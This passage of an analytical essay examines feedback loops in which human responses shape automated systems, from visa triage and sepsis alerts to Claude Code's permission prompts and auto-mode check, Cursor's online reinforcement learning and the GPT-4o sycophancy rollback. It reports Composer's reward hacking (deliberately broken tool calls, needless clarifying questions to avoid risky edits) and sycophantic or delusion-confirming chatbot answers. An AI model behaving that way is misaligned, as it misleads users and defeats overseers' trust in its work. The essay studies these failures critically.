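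Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", but the Home Office strongly disputed this. Three years later, in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, Bolt (2020) was confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. It was less clear that they assessed every green application on its merits, since staff at Croydon said they granted 99.5% of green applications. Several officers said the service relied too much on the tool to identify risks.

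The difference in refusal rates doesn't prove that the colors influenced officers, because a tool that sorted applications accurately would also produce one. A better test would be to show officers the same applications with different ratings.

The inspection reports contain less detail about the data fed back into the tool. In 2017, managers told inspectors that they gave it data on known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and updated it using intelligence and feedback from officers. For the 2020 report, a senior manager wrote that the centers used "outcome-based data". Neither description makes clear whether a refusal counted as evidence of risk.

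The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, alleged in a legal challenge with the campaign group Foxglove that the Home Office's immigration "streaming tool" reinforced its own ratings. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains the argument. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and applicants from those countries automatically got a red rating. A nationality could join the list if it had many "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as abuses such as overstaying. Red ratings would therefore lead to refusals that kept the nationality on the list.

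Such a loop could make two equally risky countries look very different. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each country, and 2% of those admitted from each overstay. Officers refuse 510 applicants from the first country, whose applicants are rated red, and 40 from the second, whose applicants are rated green. About 10 people from the first country and 19 from the second overstay. Counting refusals as adverse events gives totals of 520 and 59, so the first country looks about nine times as risky. Counting only overstays would avoid this, but the Home Office would still not know how the 510 people it refused would have behaved.

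The Home Office confirmed that the tool used nationality but denied that it discriminated. According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, the department agreed to stop using it from August 7, 2020, before the case could be heard, so no court ruled on the alleged loop. If the blog describes the listing rule correctly, the loop was possible, but showing that it kept any particular country on the list would require that country's figures over several years, with refusals counted separately from abuses. The blog also reports that Foxglove cited the 2017 inspection as finding that the tool had become a de facto decision-maker, when Bolt had described only a risk of this.

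Counts of actual abuse also depend on how hard staff look for it. The 2020 inspection found that forgery detections across the visa service fell from 16,280 in 2015–16 to 6,610 in 2017–18. A senior manager explained that staff had moved away from verifying documents when they were going to refuse the application anyway. A tool that used these counts would have shown a steep fall in forgery even if applicants were submitting as many forged documents as before.

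Some habits continued after the tool was replaced by one that sorts applications by complexity. *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found no evidence that this sorting affected the decision in 81% of the cases sampled. In the other 19%, officers had noted that they took the sorting into account, which they said was a standard phrase. But staff at one center used unofficial risk profiles from a shared notebook. Inspectors also learned of a local requirement to refer first-time travelers from Africa to a senior caseworker, which was not in the official guidance. Refusals that result from extra checks like these could enter the data for a later tool, even if the current one ignores nationality.

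### Clinicians' actions as model inputs

The decision to examine someone can also affect a model's score directly, before the case is labeled. Doctors who suspect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, often order a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics. If a model uses these orders as inputs, a high score may partly reflect that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this with the Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used in US hospitals. They examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model calculated a new score every 20 minutes, and they compared its performance with different cutoff times.

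| Scores included | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In the last row, an alert was correct about as often as a random choice of patient would have been. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the model often did well only after clinicians had acted.

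Losing access to doctors' suspicions may explain only part of the fall, because a model also has less information of other kinds early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, between the last two cutoffs, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. More than half of the Epic model's loss might therefore have happened even if it hadn't relied on orders. The remaining 0.06 is consistent with the loss of doctors' suspicions, although the two models differed in other ways.

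The method may also have made the scores look less accurate than they were. The researchers used each patient's highest score before the cutoff, and patients scored over a longer period had more chances of a high one. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours.

Epic responded, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, that organizations using the model with different workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients. The Michigan figures and Epic's claim could both be true, since a late alert might still speed up treatment that a doctor was only considering. The Michigan figures come from one hospital and from stays between 2018 and 2020, so they don't measure the sepsis models that hospitals use in 2026.

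Even a model that uses no orders can alert late because of how its label is defined. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use for their training labels. A model that predicted that label four hours ahead would still alert three hours after the average clinician would have started antibiotics.

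Staff who dismiss a correct alert may be acting sensibly because they are already treating the patient, but the log still records an override.

If alerts also lead to orders, an order can become weaker evidence of disease. Suppose doctors order blood cultures for 100 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis. The hospital then requires a culture after every alert, which adds 200 patients, 5 of whom have sepsis. The share of patients with orders who have sepsis falls from 40% to 15%. Without retraining, the model still raises the score as much for an order as it did before, so an alert can raise the same patient's later scores, as extra measurements could with CHARTwatch. Retraining would reduce the weight of an order, but the model would then also give less weight to orders based on a doctor's own suspicion, unless the hospital recorded which orders came from doctors and which from the rule.

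## When alerts are retuned or removed because people ignore them

When doctors dismiss a warning 95% of the time, a hospital may raise the warning's threshold, mute repeats or switch it off. A software company may stop asking a question that users nearly always answer yes. Both decisions are based largely on records of how people responded.

Override records are hard to interpret. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect inattention, but also a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. The paper advises managers not to rely on a single override rate.

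### Filters trained on overrides

Clinicians override 46% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to studies cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), so hospitals have good reason to want fewer alerts. One approach is to train a second model on clinicians' past responses to predict which alerts they will dismiss, and then hide those.

Suppose a drug alert fires 1,000 times and doctors override it 950 times, but in 30 of those cases the alert was right. A filter that predicts overrides perfectly will hide all 950 alerts, including the 30 correct ones, because nothing in the log marks those overrides as mistakes. The table compares this filter with an ideal one that hides every incorrect alert and no correct ones, assuming that the 50 alerts the doctors accepted were all correct.

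| | No filter | Filter that predicts overrides | Filter that knows which alerts are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 50 | 80 |
| Correct alerts shown | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Correct alerts hidden | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 100% | 100% |

The first filter hides 30 of the 80 correct warnings. It still looks flawless in the log, because acceptance rises from 5% to 100% and doctors see every alert they would have accepted.

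Removing those 30 alerts may do no harm at first, since the same doctors would have dismissed them anyway. But a doctor who saw 80 alerts instead of 1,000 might well have acted on some of the 30 if the filter hadn't removed them. The filter also removes the overrides from the log, so a pharmacist who audits overrides can no longer find the mistakes.

The real number of mistaken overrides varies widely. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care and judged only 68% appropriate. At that rate, 950 overrides would include about 300 mistakes. But the sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* gives figures closer to the example. About 73 of every 1,000 alerts were clinically appropriate,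 and physicians responded wrongly to just under 40 of those.

Developers have mostly tested such filters against the log. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies, two of which predicted users' responses. The larger of these two used 3.5 million alerts from a US university medical center. Its best model would have hidden 54% of them while keeping at least 99% of those that users had responded to. This limit protects only the alerts that users already responded to, so the filter in the example would easily meet it and still hide all 30 of the correct alerts that doctors had dismissed.

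The smaller study, *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), used 6,453 prescriptions from Taiwan. Its best model predicted physicians' responses with 89% accuracy, which measures agreement with what the physicians did, including their mistakes. Graafsma and colleagues found no hospital using either filter when they searched the literature in May 2023.

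A filter can use evidence about the patient instead. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for allergy alerts that are wrong because the patient is known to tolerate the drug. That evidence doesn't depend on whether doctors have been reading the alerts.

### A filter in daily use

*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter, trained on past overrides, that was used at NYU Langone Health in New York to decide whether to show primary care clinicians a reminder about shingles vaccination. Clinicians had responded to 16% of these reminders and ordered the vaccine after 5%. The filter used details of the patient and the clinician, but gave most weight to the clinician's history of responses. It was retrained every day and hid the reminders least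 likely to get a response, with a target of hiding about half.

Chen and colleagues switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks and compared the number of vaccine orders. They compared totals because clinicians can't respond to hidden reminders, so there was no way to count which ones would have led to an order. The filter hid 43.7% of the reminders. Clinicians placed an average of 326.3 orders a week with the filter on and 331.3 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

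Counting vaccine orders is a much better check than the log, because an order is useful in itself and clinicians can place one without a reminder. But three weeks of each condition is very little data. A rough calculation from the weekly averages and their spread does not rule out a loss of about 40 orders a week, or 12%.

The number of orders can also stay stable while a problem that existed before the filter continues. If a clinician ignores every reminder, hiding them doesn't reduce orders, and the clinician's patients remain unvaccinated. Response rates at NYU ranged from 0% to 92%, so the filter would tend to hide the most reminders from the clinicians who had been missing the most opportunities to vaccinate.

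Those clinicians would then have fewer chances to show that their habits had changed. If the daily retraining counted hidden reminders as ignored, the clinicians' apparent response rates would fall further and the filter would hide more reminders. The pilot limited this risk because its filter never hid reminders for a patient's first primary care visit and didn't cover walk-in visits.

Chen and colleagues also warned that clinicians might respond and order less as they got used to fewer reminders. Response rates gradually fell during the six weeks, but the researchers attributed this to the usual decline in responses over time. Six weeks is too short to tell whether the clinicians and the filter were adapting to each other.

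### Keeping a person between the override and the change

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, researchers used a similar model only to make suggestions. In one example from the center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), users are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert if the patient is in hospice care. Anyone reading this can see why clinicians ignore the alert and judge whether their reason is good.

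Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and clinicians indicated in interviews that another 20 agreed with best practice. These 96 changes would have eliminated 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. A fully automatic filter would also have applied the other 1,631 suggestions, which may have been good but had neither kind of support.

Doctors and researchers have long known that frequent overrides are a poor reason to switch an alert off. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008), a Dutch hospital study, found limited opportunities to do so safely and questioned several of the reasons for suppressing alerts. Hospitals that switch alerts off can at least check what happens next, as in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, which tracked prescribing after a reduction in specific alerts.

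*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) reviewed research published up to March 2024. It found that alert filters that learn from individual prescribers' responses had proved feasible at single sites, but no multisite randomized trial had tested whether they reduce adverse drug events.

### Muting repeats

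Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires, as St. Michael's does with CHARTwatch, and this can hide useful warnings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of an eight-hour mute on the second version of Epic's sepsis model, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals where the model ran without showing its scores to staff.

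The researchers checked each hour whether the model's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC was 0.62 without muting and 0.53 with it, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been timely. If an alert fires at midnight and the patient develops sepsis at 9 a.m., the alert counts as false because it came more than eight hours ahead. The mute then blocks any alert until 8 a.m., so the next one can give staff at most an hour's warning.

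This is especially likely soon after admission. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions were high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. Because 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours, an early false alarm can mute the model for much of the period when sepsis is most likely to begin.

However, the drop in AUC may exaggerate the harm, because a mute also blocks repeats of correct alerts. If the analysis counted those repeats as misses, some of the drop came from warnings that staff would already have had.

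### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Programmers can develop similar habits with coding agents, which run commands on a computer as well as write code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. These permission prompts are alerts too, but a programmer who has stopped reading them approves them instead of dismissing them the way a doctor dismisses unread warnings.

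Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of prompts. It called their loss of attention "approval fatigue". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

The contrast suggests that users push back when they have something substantial to judge. It doesn't prove that they approve commands carelessly, because users are more likely to want changes to a plan, and most commands are routine. If 97% of the commands were safe and wanted, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them.

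Many users were also avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. The share of users with rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off entirely.

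### The planted command

To find out whether people were reading the permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

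The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that they rejected.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
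| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. A person who clicks through prompts out of habit therefore adds very little protection, especially against commands the check misses.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. The drop looks like alert fatigue developing within hours, but it may instead reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one planted command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures.

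The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Programmers might look more carefully at a command that could destroy a month of their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

Anthropic also sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports in its announcement that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The planted-command result is large enough that modest flaws in the study wouldn't reverse it, but an independent test with people working on their own projects would be much stronger evidence.

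Anthropic examined some real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This supports the test result, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The comparison also leaves out every session that wasn't flagged. If the safety systems flagged a larger share of harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages would differ even if the two modes were equally safe.

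### From habit to default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. Users who had already chosen another setting could keep it. On October 22, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in both the terminal and the VS Code editor.

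This feedback loop runs through product design. Users stopped reading the prompts, their approvals and settings showed up in Anthropic's data, and the company replaced most of the prompts. The users' habit influenced the decision to change the default, but Anthropic designed the check to block harmful actions, not just to imitate approvals, and tested it on commands known to be dangerous. A filter trained to predict approvals could reach 97% accuracy by approving everything, but it would then catch no dangerous commands.

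The change is a clear improvement for the average tester. Out of 100 dangerous commands like those in the test, about 86 would get past the tester and 11 past the check. The gain could be larger for users who had turned the prompts off.

Careful reviewers might lose some protection. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people catch far more of them than others. Someone who reliably caught more than 89% would be safer with manual approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the automated check "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In August the company still recommended that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on.

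The new default also gives people less practice at reviewing commands, so they may do it badly when the stakes are high. But having fewer prompts may instead improve their reviews, because a person who sees two a day has more reason to read each one than a person who sees two hundred. Nobody has measured whether users get better or worse at reviewing commands after the switch. The colonoscopy studies of skill loss gave mixed results, and they concern a very different skill.

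### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that, when manual approval was still the default, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work Claude does before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action.

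That is a reasonable interpretation, but the increase in interruptions is weak evidence that users would stop a dangerous command. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five most common reasons was specifically about danger. Users may also interrupt too late, because a command can delete files in less than a second.

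Interruptions per turn can also rise while interventions per command fall. Suppose that 100 turns contain 2,000 commands. A user who reviews each command, rejects 3% of them and interrupts 5% of turns intervenes 65 times. A user who auto-approves every command and interrupts 9% of turns intervenes 9 times. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

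Fewer interventions may be sensible if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The study also compares people with different amounts of experience, and those who stayed for 750 sessions probably trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after 20.

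The change of default will make later comparisons of this kind harder. Before August 2026, new users got manual approval unless they changed the settings, so the company could observe how ordinary users responded to prompts as they gained experience. Now most people who review every command have chosen to do so, and they are probably more careful than average. If they catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, that won't show how well everyone else would review commands.

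## When assistants are trained on what users accept and rate highly

A company that makes a coding assistant doesn't know in advance which line of code each programmer wants, but it can see whether the programmer accepted a suggestion or typed something else. AI developers turn such reactions into a reward, a number that scores the model's behavior, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded behavior more common. A model can get more reward by being more useful, or by producing things that people approve without checking.

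### From a keystroke to a reward

The code editor Cursor, now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), has built-in AI assistants. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company behind Cursor trains Tab on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

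In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, then:

expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestions below that point, without a separate filter. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

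According to the same post, GitHub Copilot used an older approach in 2022, with a separate filter that scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. One feature was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so a single rejection could affect what the programmer saw next without any retraining.

Cursor's training method needs users' responses to the version being updated, because responses to an older version would push the model in the wrong direction. The company therefore has to release each version to users before it can train the next. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, fast enough for a dozen or more rounds a day.

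The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if users had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The drop in rejections helps people who find wrong suggestions distracting, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

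How the software logs rejections can also affect what the assistant learns. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who decides to accept a long suggestion after checking it for 12 seconds has already been recorded as rejecting it. Training on such data would favor code that people accept quickly.

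A small change in how carefully users check can reverse what the model learns. If users reject 80% of Tab's plausible but wrong suggestions, the expected reward for showing one is −0.05, and training discourages them. If users reject only 70%, the expected reward rises to +0.05, and training encourages them. The model would then show more wrong suggestions, which might make users more careful again. But if users didn't notice the errors, they would keep accepting the suggestions, and training would keep encouraging them.

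### Training an agent on users' replies

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cursor used live responses from users because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers.

In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from conversations with the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for serious regressions, and releases it if the tests go well. The process takes about five hours.

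The company ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users at the same time. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't include the size of the test or any margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to protect its reward without helping users, a problem known as reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent gives to read a file or run a command. Engineers had been discarding examples with broken calls, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time. A real attempt averages −0.4, while a broken call scores 0. The engineers removed this advantage by counting broken calls as negative examples.

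The second involved clarifying questions. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, and it made edits much less often. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but that is often the right choice for a tool that interrupts people as they type, and rarely the right one for an agent that someone has asked to do a job.

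Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving than a benchmark. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. The argument depends on that condition, which holds fairly well for broken calls and needless questions, since these delay users, but much less well for a hidden security flaw, which nobody may notice for months, or for flattery, which people may enjoy.

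Cursor also uses delayed signals to improve the software around its models. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error report as a sign of failure.

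Waiting gives users time to run the code and discover problems, so these signals should be better than a keystroke, but they still depend on how thoroughly users check the code. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes of equal size, 20 of which contain a bug. The Keep Rate is 85% if programmers find and replace 15 of the faulty changes, and 95% if they find only 5. Programmers who find fewer bugs also send fewer complaints, so the agent looks better by both measures when programmers check less.

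Longer tasks could make this better or worse. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Cursor expects agents to work for several hours between responses. The company argues that feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. But a finished result can contain far more code than anyone will read. Cursor is also considering versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations, which could learn a team's blind spots along with its coding style.

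Models can also learn from users' behavior through ordinary training data. In July 2026, Cursor announced Grok 4.5, a model it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that recorded many kinds of interaction between users, code and software tools. Cursor recommends the model for finance and legal work as well as programming, so programmers' habits could influence a model that people in other professions use.

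### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of a user-feedback signal occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it favored pleasing users over being honest. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

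OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. It explains that training combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

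This could happen even if the primary signal stays the same. For example, suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and the model can either answer frankly or flatter them.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reward from user ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with 20% weight on ratings | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total with 40% weight on ratings | 0.68 | 0.72 |

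Training favors the frank answer until ratings make up a third of the total, and the flattering one beyond that. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or separate the effects of these changes. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which used fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small A/B test, which relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also looked good because the users who tried the model seemed to like it. This test had the same weakness as the reward, because users who gave flattery a thumbs-up during training would do the same during the test.

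Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company relied on the favorable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to experts' hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early. It also promised to collect feedback that heavily weighted long-term satisfaction. Users would be able to choose among personalities and give feedback in real time. These options could help people who want blunter answers, but they would also let someone who enjoys flattery ask for more of it.

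The episode is good evidence that users' approval can help push a model in a harmful direction. It isn't evidence that users and the model adapted to each other, because the flawed version was in general use for only a few days. OpenAI did observe that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, but it didn't show that people had become more tolerant of flattery, or that such a change had affected the model.

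### What users rate highly

A later study looked more closely at what user approval actually measures. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

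It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

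The study examined approval using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table combines results from both samples, and its severe rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Type of distortion | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases | Ratings where there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings where distortion seemed to have occurred |
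|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development. The bias in ratings may therefore matter more for people who ask for personal advice than for programmers.

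The last column of the table suggests that the timing of feedback matters. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it. They gave low ratings, but someone who liked a draft and hadn't yet sent it might well have rated it highly. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes the general point that developers often collect feedback before people have acted on an answer, checked it or experienced the consequences.

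Waiting longer wouldn't correct every rating, however. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most indicated that they still held those beliefs rather than expressing regret. Surveying the same people later could find them satisfied again.

The ratings have other limits. Each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Differences in topic are less likely to explain the pattern, because it was consistent across all topics.

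The study shows that ratings are a biased signal. It doesn't show that Anthropic trained a model on these ratings or that such training caused the conversations. Sharma and colleagues did test a related part of the training process, the preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer so that developers can use its scores as rewards.

The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from groups of different sizes. Selecting from a larger group imitates stronger training. If the preference model had favored disempowering answers, their share among the selected answers should have risen with group size, but it didn't change substantially.

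The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, therefore neither strongly shared the bias in users' ratings nor corrected for it. But the prompts were unusual by design, and the model that graded the answers sometimes gave different grades to seemingly equivalent ones, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### Whether users' standards change too

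A biased signal is part of mutual adaptation only if the model has changed what users accept and a later version is trained partly on their new reactions.

One trend in the rated conversations looks like such a loop. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, and the researchers mention feedback loops as one possible explanation.

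Several simpler explanations fit equally well. People may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. As models improve, users may also send fewer complaints about basic failures, which would raise the share of every other kind of conversation in the sample. The researchers didn't follow individual users across conversations, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

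*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed individual users through records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It examined how much they used the chatbot, how complex their language was, what they asked for and whether they completed their tasks. Some trends that looked like users learning over time arose because new users differed from earlier ones. People who later became heavy users also behaved differently from others early on.

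The same thing could happen with approval. Suppose 1,000 users accept 30% of a model's suggestions, and then 1,000 new users join who accept 50%. If both groups see equally many suggestions, the average rises to 40%, although nobody has lowered their standards. The Copilot study is a good reason to distrust conclusions about habits based on averages. But it measured broad features of people's use, not how often they accepted wrong answers, so users' standards could have changed without affecting its results.

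A/B tests like Cursor's can't settle the question either. If all programmers gradually check less, both groups are affected, and the difference between them may stay the same. If one version makes its users less careful, they may keep more of its code, and that version may win the test.

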